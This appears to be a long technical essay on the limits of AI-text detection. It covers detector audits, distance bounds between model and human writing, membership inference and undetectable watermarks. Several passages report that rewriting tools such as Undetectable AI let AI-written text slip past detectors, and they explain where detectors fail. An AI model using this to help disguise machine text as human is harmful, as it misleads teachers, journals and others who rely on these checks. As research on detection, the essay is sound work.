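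Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Nobody knows how many of these authors had used AI, so the correct flags can't be separated from any false ones. Texts from before ChatGPT are better for measuring false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors had very low false positive rates on application essays from that period when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. Pangram's rate was much higher when the label "mixed" counted too.

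The study also contradicts part of the audit. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial program that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors, and Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Karr and colleagues used a rival program, Undetectable AI, and both Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of the AI versions. The two studies differ in the rewriting program, the type of text and the date, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. A detector's success against one such program is apparently a poor guide to its success against another.

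In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) denies a reader's accusation that he used AI for part of an essay. Pangram rated that section, of about 300 words, as 100% AI-written with high confidence. It rated the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human with high confidence. At least one of those verdicts was wrong, whoever wrote the section. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a high-confidence verdict can be wrong.

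### Models trained on particular writers

The most direct challenge to this view comes from models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further, on a particular kind of human writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of creative writing programmes and three chatbots for passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Pangram flagged 97% of the chatbots' passages and none of the human ones. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of one author at a time. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages, and GPTZero flagged none.

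Readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages to the chatbots' on both style and quality, but they preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating its output cost a median of $81 per author, so many people could afford to do it.

These results fit the post-training explanation, since fine-tuning on books returns the model to imitating human text. They fit the convergence view equally well, because Ganie and Silva's argument also relies on pressure to imitate human text. The results don't show how close the fine-tuned text came to the authors' own writing. Pangram was trained to recognise text from other sources, so a detector trained on the fine-tuned models' output might have caught far more of it.

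*When Detection Fails* (2025) comes closer to answering that question, for short social media posts. It tested classifiers trained on the same kind of text they had to judge. They identified posts almost perfectly when an ordinary version of GPT-4o mini wrote them from only a topic. Their accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points lower on posts from GPT-4o fine-tuned on a larger set of real posts. In a similar comparison, human readers' accuracy fell from 61.2% to 53.9%. If the best classifier was still right about 70% of the time on balanced data, the total variation distance (TV) was at least 0.4, but that accuracy is too low for a university to base accusations on.

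### Detectors and the models of 2026

The Chicago audit used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might no longer write differently from people. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models had only a short prompt, Pangram caught all 297 of their passages, GPTZero missed two and OriginalityAI missed one. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while OriginalityAI flagged 4%. *one pager brief on pangram labs* gives the company's own detection rate for text by a still later model, Claude Fable 5, as 99.64%.

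The detectors did worse when Epoch AI asked the same models to imitate a particular author. Pangram missed 10% of those passages, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. They did worst on scientific writing, missing 24% to 29% of passages. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss; otherwise, Pangram's overall miss rate would be 6%.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) examines what happens to a detector as new models appear. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. The newest version dated from August 2026. They then trained their own detectors and set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1%.

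Detectors trained on a version's own rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.99 for a typical version. This is the best evidence so far that recent models have not converged on human writing, at least in this one genre. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a new model from Meta.

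Muse-Glimmer's vocabulary differed from its predecessors', but its writing was still not close to human writing. A detector trained on its rewrites caught 97.4% of them. Detecting many versions at once was harder. A single detector trained on a sample from all 23 versions missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and running 23 separate detectors together wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts.

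Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and its miss rate ran from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. The miss rate had no significant relation to a model's release date. Epoch AI had used the same version of Pangram and found no misses on plain prompts, so the difference must come from the models, the kind of text or the way the models produced it.

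These figures are recent, but they describe version 3.3.2 of Pangram, which its developer retired on September 30, 2026. A good benchmark result shows that a particular version of a detector can distinguish a particular set of AI sources from a particular set of human ones. If a developer released a model next month whose essays had a TV of 0.05 from students' essays, no detector could reliably tell whether a single essay came from that model or a student, even though every result in the Chicago audit would still be correct.

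## Whether closeness per word means closeness per passage

A model can choose each word almost as people do and still write essays that a detector could tell from theirs, because an essay has hundreds of words and each may add a little evidence. Sadasivan and colleagues, like Ganie and Silva, consider a passage of fixed length as models improve, while Chakraborty and colleagues consider longer and longer text from the same model. Both arguments are mathematically valid, and they conflict only when someone applies one of them to a real essay without comparing the gap per word with the number of words.

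### Better models against longer passages

In a proof about longer texts, Wu and colleagues use an equivalent definition of total variation distance (TV). If human passages are paired with AI passages so that as many pairs as possible are identical, TV is the share of pairs that still differ by even one word. Closeness per word would instead be measured by the share of word positions at which the paired texts differ. Varshney and colleagues cite a theorem in which this second share shrinks to zero as a simple statistical model of language learns from more text. But if paired texts differed at one position in a thousand, two 1,000-word essays would still differ in one place on average, and TV could be anything up to 1. Varshney and colleagues can connect the theorem to detection only through a conjecture.

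The squared Hellinger distance for a single token, H² = Σ (√m(x) − √h(x))², shows how model quality and length trade off. Multiplying out the square gives H² = 2 − 2B, where B = Σ √(m(x)h(x)). B is 1 if the sources are identical and smaller otherwise. Probabilities of independent tokens multiply, so the same sum for n tokens is Bⁿ, and

1 − Bⁿ ≤ TV for n tokens ≤ √(1 − (Bⁿ)²).

When H² is small, Bⁿ is close to exp(−nH²/2), so the bounds on TV depend on the product n × H². As models improve and passages lengthen, TV goes to 0 if this product goes to 0, and to 1 if the product grows without bound. If the product settles at a constant c, TV stays between 1 − exp(−c/2) and √(1 − exp(−c)), or between 0.39 and 0.80 when c = 1.

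In the earlier word example, the model writes A 5 percentage points more often than people do. H² is about the square of that gap, or 0.0025, so multiplying it by 400 words gives 1. The table shows how this product changes if better models cut the gap tenfold, and then tenfold again, under different schedules for passage length.

| Length at each step, starting from 400 words | TV at a gap of 5 points | TV at 0.5 points | TV at 0.05 points |
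| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 10 times as long | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 100 times as long | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 times as long | 0.68 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

The conclusion therefore depends on which quantity is held fixed. TV goes to 0 if the length stays fixed while the gap shrinks towards zero, and to 1 if the gap stays fixed while the text grows without limit. An instructor sets the length of an essay, and that length doesn't grow as models improve, so the first case describes a classroom in the long run, provided that the gap really does shrink towards zero. For any particular model, the result depends on how large the product is at the length of the assignment.

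### Contiguity and false accusations

When the product settles at a constant, Le Cam's concept of contiguity shows whether a detector can avoid false accusations, which TV alone doesn't show. AI sources are contiguous to human sources if, whenever the probability of a set of passages shrinks to zero under the human sources, it also shrinks to zero under the AI sources. A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of its flagged passages under the human sources, and its true positive rate (TPR) is their probability under the AI sources. Under contiguity, pushing the FPR to zero therefore pushes the TPR to zero as well.

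The third row of the table is a case of contiguity. Although its TV is 0.68, the best detector catches only 37% of AI passages at an FPR of 1%, about 4% at one in 10,000, and about 0.3% at one in a million.

Suppose instead that the strange character only the model writes becomes rarer as models improve, while passages lengthen so that each AI passage still contains one on average. The product n × H² again approaches 1, and TV approaches 0.63, slightly lower than for the word choice. But contiguity fails, because passages containing the character have zero probability under the human source and a total probability of 63% under the AI source. A detector that flags those passages catches 63% of the AI passages with no false accusations.

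### Loss per token and the limit on a passage

In the training argument, Ganie applies Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), to whole passages, while scaling laws report the loss per token. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a passage is the sum of the divergences at each position, even if the tokens depend on one another. The divergence at a position is the average divergence between the human and AI distributions of the next token, given the human text so far. A 500-token passage therefore has 500 times the average divergence per token.

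A well-known scaling law shows how much this matters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred models:

loss per token = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 nats are a floor, the loss that the formula predicts for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. Their own model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which puts it 0.083 + 0.163, or about 0.25 nats, above the floor.

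If the floor equals the entropy of human text, the KL divergence is about 0.25 nats per token, or about 123 nats over 500 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then bounds TV by √(123/2), or about 7.8, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1. At this divergence, the bound exceeds 1 for any passage longer than eight tokens. For a 500-token passage, the bound is below 1 only if the divergence is below 2/500, or 0.004 nats per token. It guarantees a TV of at most 0.05 only if the divergence is at most 0.00001 nats per token.

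This illustration is not an estimate for any current model, because Chinchilla dates from 2022 and newer models predict text better. The floor is also an extrapolation far beyond any trained model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data recovered from a graph in the original paper. Their floor is 1.82 nats, which leaves Chinchilla about 0.16 nats above it, or 78 nats over 500 tokens. Pinsker's limit is then 6.3, which is just as uninformative. The two floors differ by 0.13 nats, about 32 times the 0.004 nats per token below which the inequality becomes informative for a passage of this length. Fits of this kind are therefore much too imprecise to show that a model has come that close to the floor.

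Enlarging models and their training data would take a very long time to close the gap on its own. If both terms above the floor shrank by the same factor, reaching 0.004 nats would take about 38,000 times as many parameters and 23,000 times as much data under the later fit, and far more of both under the original one. Better training methods could shorten this. Even then, the floor may lie above the entropy of human text, which would make the true KL divergence larger than the distance to the floor.

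The limit from Pinsker's inequality can quickly become too loose to restrict a detector, although Silva presents its growth with the square root of the number of texts as slow. TV cannot exceed 1, and on the original Chinchilla fit the limit for one token is already 0.35, so it stops restricting a detector once it has about tripled. Going from one token to 500 multiplies it by 22.

The inequality gives a useful bound when the divergence is small. In the word example, it limits TV to 0.50 after 100 words, when the true value is 0.38, and the bound reaches 1 only at about 398 words. If a model's writing were as close to human writing as the two distributions in that example are to each other, the training argument would be strong for short passages.

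### Why a large KL divergence doesn't prove detectability

An upper limit that rules out no values of TV still allows TV to be small. Even a KL divergence of 123 nats is compatible with a small TV, because KL divergence is an average and a few unusual passages can produce nearly all of it.

Suppose 5% of human passages are in a dialect that a model has hardly learned and almost never writes. On these passages, its predictions are about 4.9 nats per token worse than the best possible. On the other 95%, it matches human writing perfectly. Averaged over all human passages of 500 tokens, the KL divergence is again about 123 nats, yet TV is only about 0.05. A passage in the dialect is almost certainly human, but a detector can't tell the other human passages from the model's. So at an FPR of 1%, the best detector would catch barely more than 1% of the AI text.

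Doubling the length would double the KL divergence to about 246 nats but leave TV at 0.05. So longer passages aren't necessarily easier to judge, even when KL divergence grows in proportion to length.

What a detector needs is steady growth in the evidence within nearly every passage. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum over tokens:

ln [m(x)/h(x)] = Σ ln [m(next token | text so far)/h(next token | text so far)].

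If the model is writing, the expected value of each term, given the text so far, is the KL divergence of the model's next-token distribution from the human one, which is never negative. If a person is writing, the expected value is never positive. The sum therefore tends to drift up on AI text and down on human text, with random fluctuations. In the word example, the drift is about 0.005 per word and a typical fluctuation after n words is about 0.1√n, so the total drift matches the typical fluctuation at about 400 words and exceeds it in longer passages.

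Both error rates go to zero if the average drift per token stays above some positive value in almost every passage and the individual terms don't vary too much. The dialect example doesn't meet this condition, because the sum falls sharply in 5% of human passages and stays flat in the rest. Varshney and colleagues require a similar condition when they extend their error formula to dependent text. Whether real writing meets the condition is an empirical question, and several recent theorems are relevant to it.

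### Tests of one passage against a known model

A model's developer, or anyone with an open model, can compute the probabilities that the model gives to each next token. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proves that as a text written by the model gets longer, its log-perplexity (the average surprise of its tokens) converges to the average surprise that the model's probabilities imply. The test of Radvand and colleagues uses the gap between these two averages. The theorem requires only that every token the model can produce has at least some minimum probability, such as one in ten billion.

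They tested it on texts by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The texts' log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value. Under Llama, an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT both had log-perplexity several standard deviations above the expected value. The test could therefore separate Llama's writing from other writing at about 1,000 tokens, but it identifies one model's writing rather than AI writing in general, since it grouped the ChatGPT text with the human article.

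The theorem also describes only the model's own text, and Mudireddy and colleagues say they have not considered whether other text must behave differently. They do prove that the texts that meet their criterion are a vanishing fraction of all grammatical texts. That would make a human passage unlikely to meet the criterion if people wrote grammatical sentences at random, but people don't write that way. If a model matched the human source perfectly, human passages would meet the criterion as often as the model's own.

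Their suggested threshold, three standard deviations above the expected surprise, is one-sided in the same way. They argue less formally that it misses at most one in nine Llama texts, but they give no limit on false positives. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations less surprising than expected because Llama had memorised them. A rule with only an upper threshold would attribute both to Llama.

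Radvand and colleagues handle false positives by assuming a minimum gap. They assume that in text from any other source, actual and expected surprise differ by more than some fixed amount per token. A version of the test in their appendix treats every token with a probability below a chosen level as equally surprising. With that level at one in a thousand, and a gap of g nats per token, each error rate is at most

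2 exp[−ng²/(2 × 6.9²)].

For a gap of 1 nat, about 500 tokens guarantee that both error rates are below 1%. For a gap of 0.25 nats, the same guarantee requires about 8,100 tokens, far more than most essays contain. Halving the gap quadruples the length, as in the word example. These lengths are sufficient, but a test may work with much less text.

Experiments suggest that a single passage is often enough to identify AI writing. The researchers gave three open models the first 30 tokens of human texts and had them write continuations. At a false positive rate of at most 1%, the test caught 90% to 100% of each model's versions of news articles and stories. On Wikipedia paragraphs it caught 96% for Llama 3 but only 72% for Qwen, the largest of the three, probably because factual text leaves a writer fewer choices.

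They also varied passage length from 10 to 150 tokens. In most cases, detection came within 2 percentage points of its 150-token level somewhere between 30 and 150 tokens. Since the comparison stops at 150 tokens, it doesn't show how much a full essay would improve detection, or whether the 28% miss rate for Qwen on Wikipedia text would fall with length as the theory predicts.

Radvand and colleagues also built a test that decides which of several known models wrote a text. It offers evidence on the steady-drift condition because its theory assumes that the average KL divergence per token exceeds a minimum in every text, in both directions. With four models and texts of about 300 tokens, the test wrongly attributed a text to a given model at most 2% of the time. It missed at most 4% of texts in six of eight comparisons. The other two both involved Llama 3, where it missed 14% of news articles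 and 10% of Wikipedia texts. The researchers attribute this to Llama 3's similarity to Llama 2. Two sources that are close per token were thus harder to tell apart at a fixed length, but the test still identified most Llama 3 texts.

*AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the weakness noted earlier, that a score based on surprise misses a person's preference between two tokens that the model uses roughly equally often. The method transforms each token's surprise before adding it up, using human texts to find the transformation that best separates the sources. In a language of two tokens, this recovers the difference unless the model's probabilities are exactly equal. In tests where the detector had access to the model's probabilities, it improved on the AUROC of the best alternative by 12.5% to 37%.

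Zhou and colleagues set a threshold using a central limit theorem for dependent sequences, under which the standardised score of a long AI text follows a bell curve. This fixes the share of AI texts that the detector misses. A university would want to fix the share of honest students the detector flags, which requires the detector to learn from examples of human writing.

These tests are also harder for an instructor to use, because their probabilities depend on the prompt, which a student is unlikely to hand over, and on which model the student used. Radvand and colleagues also tried scoring texts with a small stand-in model, on a benchmark of about six million AI texts by 11 models. At an FPR of 5%, this caught 82.5% of unaltered AI texts. The result is useful evidence that human and AI writing differ, but the error guarantees no longer apply when a stand-in model does the scoring.

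### What the theory of edited text assumes

In a September 2026 paper on edited text, Li and colleagues prove that a test can succeed below their editing threshold without assuming a minimum gap between AI and human writing in every passage. For unedited text, they prove that there are tests whose two error rates go to zero as the text gets longer, unless the model writes exactly like some possible human writer.

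The steady drift comes from their assumptions about how text develops. They treat both sources as Markov processes, in which the next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and assume that every sequence of that length keeps recurring. They justify this by saying that a discussion can always move between topics through a shared one, such as philosophy. If the sources' next-token probabilities differ after even one of these sequences, a long enough text returns to it repeatedly, and the evidence accumulates.

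A 500-token essay is too short for that, because it can contain fewer than 500 of the more than 100 trillion possible three-token sequences. The theorem applies to "sufficiently large" lengths but gives no figure. It shows that any fixed difference between a model and human writers becomes detectable in a long enough text, but the difference could still be undetectable in an essay.

### How model text drifts away from human text

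A model's loss measures how well the model predicts the next token after human text. When the model writes, it continues its own text, and small departures from human writing can lead it into contexts that people rarely produce. Its passages may therefore differ from human writing more than we would expect from its loss.

Braverman and colleagues found evidence of such drift in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). As a model generated more text, its entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, rose well above its loss on human text. If the model's text and human text were statistically identical, the two figures would be equal on average at every position.

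*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models, averaging across 5,000 generated texts and 5,000 human ones. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the start of a text to the end, while the entropy of generated text rose. On Wikipedia articles and on stories, this entropy rose at similar rates in larger and smaller models.

This is the most direct evidence here against assuming that lower loss makes whole passages closer. Larger models predict human text better than smaller models, but on those two datasets they drifted about as fast when generating their own text. The drift also suggests that later parts of a generated text may carry more evidence than earlier ones.

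Still, a minority of texts that go badly wrong can raise an average, and KL divergence has the same problem. The results may also not apply to chat models, since post-training and lower temperatures usually make text more predictable. A rise in entropy shows that the sources differ, but we need a detector's error rates to know by how much.

### Shared topic, prompt and author

The calculations for independent tokens overstate the evidence in an essay when many of its words follow from a few earlier choices. Suppose a question allows two lines of argument, and a model takes the first in 55% of its essays while people take it in 50%. If the rest of the essay has the same distribution for both once the argument is chosen, the TV is 0.05 at both 50 and 5,000 words. Even a hundred words typical of the first argument give a detector no more evidence than knowing which argument the essay takes.

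Weaker dependence also has a large effect. If a detector adds up a score for each word, and the scores of any two words in a passage have a correlation of 0.05, then 400 words provide only about as much evidence as 19 independent ones. In general, n words are equivalent to n/[1 + 0.05(n − 1)] independent words, which never exceeds 20, however long the passage. A better detector could remove some of this correlation by scoring each token given everything before it, as the tests for known models do, but it would then also require an estimate of how people continue a text.

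The names and technical terms that an essay question requires also provide little evidence of who wrote an answer, because nearly every student and model answering it uses them. An experiment in which the human and AI texts cover different subjects can therefore make detection look easier than it would be in a classroom.

Differences between authors also limit the evidence a passage can provide. Suppose people use the word A at different personal rates, which average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a model's rate varies just as much from prompt to prompt around an average of 55%. A longer passage gives a better estimate of its author's rate, but no information beyond that one rate. Even with unlimited text, TV can't exceed about 0.38, which is also its value for 100 independent words when every person uses A exactly 50% of the time and the model always uses it 55%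 of the time.

This ceiling applies to a single habit. A detector that measures many habits can do better if those habits vary independently between people, and the strong results on current models suggest that such detectors find substantial evidence within a few hundred words. Dependence between words can also help a detector if the model arranges or repeats words differently than people do. The number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of the evidence in a passage.

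### A measurement that would settle the question

It would be most useful to measure how long a passage must be for reliable detection, and how that length changes over successive models. Researchers could collect human and AI answers to the same questions, train a new detector for each model, and record how many tokens it needs to catch 90% of AI passages at a false positive rate of 1%. The human test passages should come from people whose writing was not in the training data, so that errors caused by differences between authors are counted. If the required length rose beyond that of an ordinary essay, that would support the convergence view for essays. If it stayed at a few hundred tokens while the loss kept falling, closeness per token would evidently not be producing closeness per passage.

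Nakajima and Mizuno's study, which used a separate detector for each model version, comes closest to this, but it covered only scientific abstracts and doesn't show how the required length has changed.

Such a study could prove that a model is detectable, but not that it is undetectable. That would require the human probabilities, which are unknown, so researchers could use a known model as a stand-in for the human population. They would train models of increasing size on its output, then calculate the probability of complete 500-token passages under each trained model, m(x), and under the stand-in, h(x). TV is the average of 1 − m(x)/h(x) over passages from the stand-in, with negative values counted as zero. Because every value in this average lies between 0 and 1, 2,500 passages would be enough to estimate TV with a standard error of at most 0.01, without summing over all possible passages.

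Sadasivan and colleagues did something similar with sequences of three tokens. Running the experiment on essay-length text would show directly whether the divergence per token falls fast enough to outweigh the increase in length. The remaining uncertainty would be whether people are as easy to imitate as the model standing in for them.

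## Whether a small average difference rules out a confident verdict on one passage

Suppose such an experiment showed that the total variation distance (TV) between whole AI and human essays had fallen to 0.05. No detector could then catch more than 6% of AI essays at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. A confident verdict on a single essay could still be possible, because TV is a sum over all possible essays, and a sum of 0.05 can come from a slight difference in nearly every essay or from a complete difference in a few.

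### Pairing the two sources

Mathematicians call the earlier pairing of AI and human passages, in which as many pairs as possible are identical, a maximal coupling. The overlap between the sources is the smaller of m(x) and h(x) for each passage x, and it adds up to 1 − TV over all passages. With probability 1 − TV, both members of a pair are the same passage, drawn in proportion to the overlap. Otherwise, the AI passage is drawn in proportion to the amount by which m(x) exceeds h(x), and the human passage in proportion to the amount by which h(x) exceeds m(x). Taken separately, the AI and human passages still follow their original sources.

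At a TV of 0.05, an average of 95 in every 100 pairs contain the same text twice. A detector that sees only the text must give identical texts the same score, so it can tell the sources apart only through the other five pairs.

If a passage is L times as probable under the AI source as under the human one, and L is above 1, a share 1/L of its appearances in AI text belongs to the overlap. When L is 100, that share is 1%, and the passage is strong evidence of AI writing. When L is 1.1, ten of every eleven appearances belong to the overlap, and nobody can tell from the text which one falls outside it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that exactly 5% of AI passages are recognisable.

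### Decisive passages

A model could write exactly as people do, except that 5% of its passages contain a phrase no person ever writes. Its total variation distance (TV) from human writing would be 0.05. A detector that looks for the phrase would catch 5% of the AI passages and never flag a human one.

Now suppose instead that human passages fall into two equally common kinds, and the model writes the first kind 55% of the time. TV is again 0.05, but every passage has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 or 0.9. With equal priors, no verdict on a passage has more than about a 53% chance of being right.

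The earlier dialect example is a third way to reach a TV of 0.05. In that example, 5% of human passages are in a dialect that the model almost never writes, which we round down to never. The table compares the best possible detector for each model.

| Model | AUROC | AI passages caught at an FPR of 1% | AI passages caught at an FPR of 0.01% | Highest likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
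| Telltale phrase | 0.525 | 5.95% | 5.01% | unlimited |
| Slight preference | 0.525 | 1.1% | 0.011% | 1.1 |
| Missing dialect | 0.525 | 1.05% | 0.0105% | 1.05 |

The telltale phrase, the slight preference and the missing dialect all have the same AUROC, but they differ greatly where false positives are very rare. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, the detector catches over 400 times as many AI passages using the telltale phrase as it does using the slight preference. The detector can't use the missing dialect to accuse anyone of using AI, but it can use it to clear someone who writes in that dialect.

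A small TV does limit how common decisive passages can be. Let S be the set of passages with a likelihood ratio of at least L. Then h(S) is at most m(S)/L, and m(S) − h(S) is at most TV, so

m(S) ≤ TV × L/(L − 1).

At a TV of 0.05, at most 5.05% of AI passages can have a likelihood ratio of 100 or higher. For a ratio of 1.1 or higher, the limit is 55%, which the slight-preference model reaches exactly. As TV shrinks, confident accusations therefore become rarer, but they can still be sound.

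### Chatbot phrases in published papers

Some published papers contain something close to a telltale phrase. In 2023, *Physica Scripta* published a paper containing the words "Regenerate response", the label on a ChatGPT button, apparently copied along with an answer. In 2024, a paper on batteries in *Surfaces and Interfaces* began its introduction with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". A case report in *Radiology Case Reports* the same year included a chatbot's apology that, as an AI language model, it had no access to patient data.

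The phrases in these papers show that somebody pasted in chatbot output, however closely the rest of the text resembles human prose. Readers could recognize the phrases without a statistical detector, but can't tell from them how much of a paper a model wrote.

The likelihood ratio of such a phrase is also finite, because people quote it in their own writing. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, describes ChatGPT's habit of introducing itself as a language model trained by OpenAI as a crude watermark, and warns that such marks are easy to remove and forge. They mostly expose authors too careless to delete them.

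Less obvious phrases require evidence that people don't use them. Suppose a phrase appears in 5% of AI passages and an investigator wants to show that its likelihood ratio is at least 100. The phrase must then appear in at most 0.05% of human passages. To establish that with 95% confidence, the investigator would have to search about 6,000 human passages without finding the phrase once. The investigator also has to choose the phrase before the search, because among thousands of candidates, some will be missing from any human sample by chance.

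### Membership inference

Privacy researchers face the same problem with averages. A membership inference test asks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model may have memorised a few texts and kept hardly any trace of the rest, so a test can do little better than chance on average and still be almost certainly right about some texts. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should therefore judge these tests by their true positive rate (TPR) at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. A test that reliably exposes a few people's records violates their privacy even if it reveals nothing about anyone else.

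*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* evaluated seven membership tests and five text detectors on both membership inference and AI-text detection. Methods that ranked high on one task tended to rank high on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, and the detector Binoculars came first on both. The paper ranks methods by AUROC because it reflects overall performance rather than performance at one threshold. That is reasonable for comparing methods in general, but a school that can tolerate one false accusation in 1,000 would need the rankings at that false positive rate, which could be quite different.

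### A guarantee for every passage

To rule out decisive passages, a proof would have to limit the likelihood ratio of every passage and not just the average difference. Suppose m(x) is at most 1.1 × h(x) for every x. Adding up both sides over the passages that a detector flags gives

TPR ≤ 1.1 × FPR

for every detector and every threshold. At an FPR of 0.01%, no detector could catch more than 0.011% of AI passages. Differential privacy, a standard for protecting the people in a dataset, uses a bound of this kind. It limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result.

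Such a bound can also allow exceptions:

TPR ≤ L × FPR + δ.

L limits how strong the ordinary evidence can be, and δ is the maximum share of AI passages that may be decisive. A bound on TV alone is the special case in which L is 1 and δ equals TV, so a share of AI passages as large as TV could be decisive.

Ganie and Silva's training argument doesn't limit every likelihood ratio. It relies on KL(h‖m), which is an average over human text, and a phrase that appears only in AI text barely affects that average. For the telltale model, KL(h‖m) is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats for a whole passage, whatever the phrase is. If the model used the phrase in one passage out of 1,000, KL(h‖m) would be only about 0.001 nats, but each of those passages would still be identifiable as AI-written. The divergence in the other direction, KL(m‖h), would be infinite.

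It would be extremely hard to reach such a limit by making AI and human writing close on each token. If every token in a 500-token passage could favour the AI source by the same factor, that factor would have to be at most about 1.0002 to keep the passage's ratio within 1.1. One odd word from the model could push the ratio above that. On the evidence here, small average differences leave room for confident verdicts on a minority of passages, although a particular model may not produce any such passages.

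### A secret key and a TV of zero

Even a TV of exactly zero doesn't rule out a confident verdict if the investigator knows something besides the text. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "begin" or "start" at some point in a passage. A secret random bit picks one of the two words, and the model follows the bit 60% of the time. The bit is equally likely to pick either word, so the overall probability of "begin" is

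½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5,

the same as before. If a passage contains 400 such choices, each with its own independent bit, every possible series of choices also keeps its original probability. A reader who doesn't know the bits has no way to tell marked text from unmarked text, even with unlimited computing power. If the model already wrote exactly as people do, the TV between its marked text and human text would be zero.

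Someone who has the watermark key, which is made up of these bits, can count how often the words match them. Text written without the key matches about 200 times out of 400, with a standard deviation of 10. The model's text matches about 240 times. A count that high would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 unmarked passages (one-sided p ≈ 0.00003).

The likelihood ratio for a count of k matches is 1.2ᵏ × 0.8⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. For 240 matches it is about 3,100, which is decisive evidence for most purposes. For 220 matches it is slightly below 1, because that count is halfway between what people and the model typically produce. Yet the p-value for 220 matches is about 0.03, so a low p-value alone can be misleading. If the key holder flags every passage with at least 224 matches, the false positive rate is just under 1% and the true positive rate is about 95%.

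This is consistent with the ceiling on AUROC that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, which depends on the total variation distance between the detector's full input for AI writing and for human writing. That distance is zero for a detector given only the text, so its AUROC can't exceed 0.5, but it is about 0.95 for a detector given both the text and the key.

The test also needs no estimate of h(x). If the key is independent of what a person wrote, each choice has a 50% chance of a match, whether the writer is a novelist or a student writing in a second language. This removes a major weakness of style-based detectors. But the bits have to be independent across choices. If a scheme derives them from the preceding words, a repeated phrase will produce the same accidental match each time, so the key holder should count it only once.

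### Undetectable watermarks

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, turn this idea into a method for any language model. They encode each token as a string of bits, so each step is a choice between 0 and 1. The key contains a random number u between 0 and 1 for each step. If the model gives 1 a probability of p, the method writes 1 when u is at most p and 0 otherwise. The chance of writing 1 is exactly p, so the text has the same distribution as it would without the watermark.

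The detector has no access to p, which depends on the user's prompt. Instead, it scores each 1 as ln(1/u) and each 0 as ln[1/(1 − u)]. Text written without the key averages 1 point per bit. In marked text, the expected score is higher by the entropy of the choice in nats, which is 0.69 for an even choice. Over 400 even choices, this adds 277 points to the expected total, while the total for unmarked text typically varies by only 20. The evidence is much stronger than in the 60% example because the key fully determines every choice.

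A key that is undetectable in one response can become detectable when the model reuses it across many. In the 60% example, suppose the model used the same 400 secret bits for every response to a prompt. Each response would look normal by itself, but two responses would agree on 208 choices on average instead of 200. In 100 responses, one word in each pair would appear about 60 times and the other about 40 times. Collecting more text helps even though the TV for one response is zero, because the responses share a key. If the responses were independent, the TV would stay at zero no matter how many were collected.

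Christ and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each response fresh random numbers. The model writes the opening normally until it has used a set amount of randomness. The method then combines the opening with the secret key to produce the numbers for the rest of the response. Openings with enough randomness almost never repeat, so the numbers almost never repeat either. The detector tries every point where the opening could end and checks whether any gives the remaining text an unusually high score.

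The fresh numbers come from a pseudorandom function, a keyed formula whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The guarantee for many responses is therefore computational indistinguishability, which means no efficient program can tell the marked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, even if it chooses each prompt after seeing earlier answers. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, explains that an undetectable watermark can't have a stronger, purely statistical guarantee. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every possible key on a large collection of responses. So the TV between large marked and unmarked collections may be close to 1, but nobody without the key could use that difference in practice.

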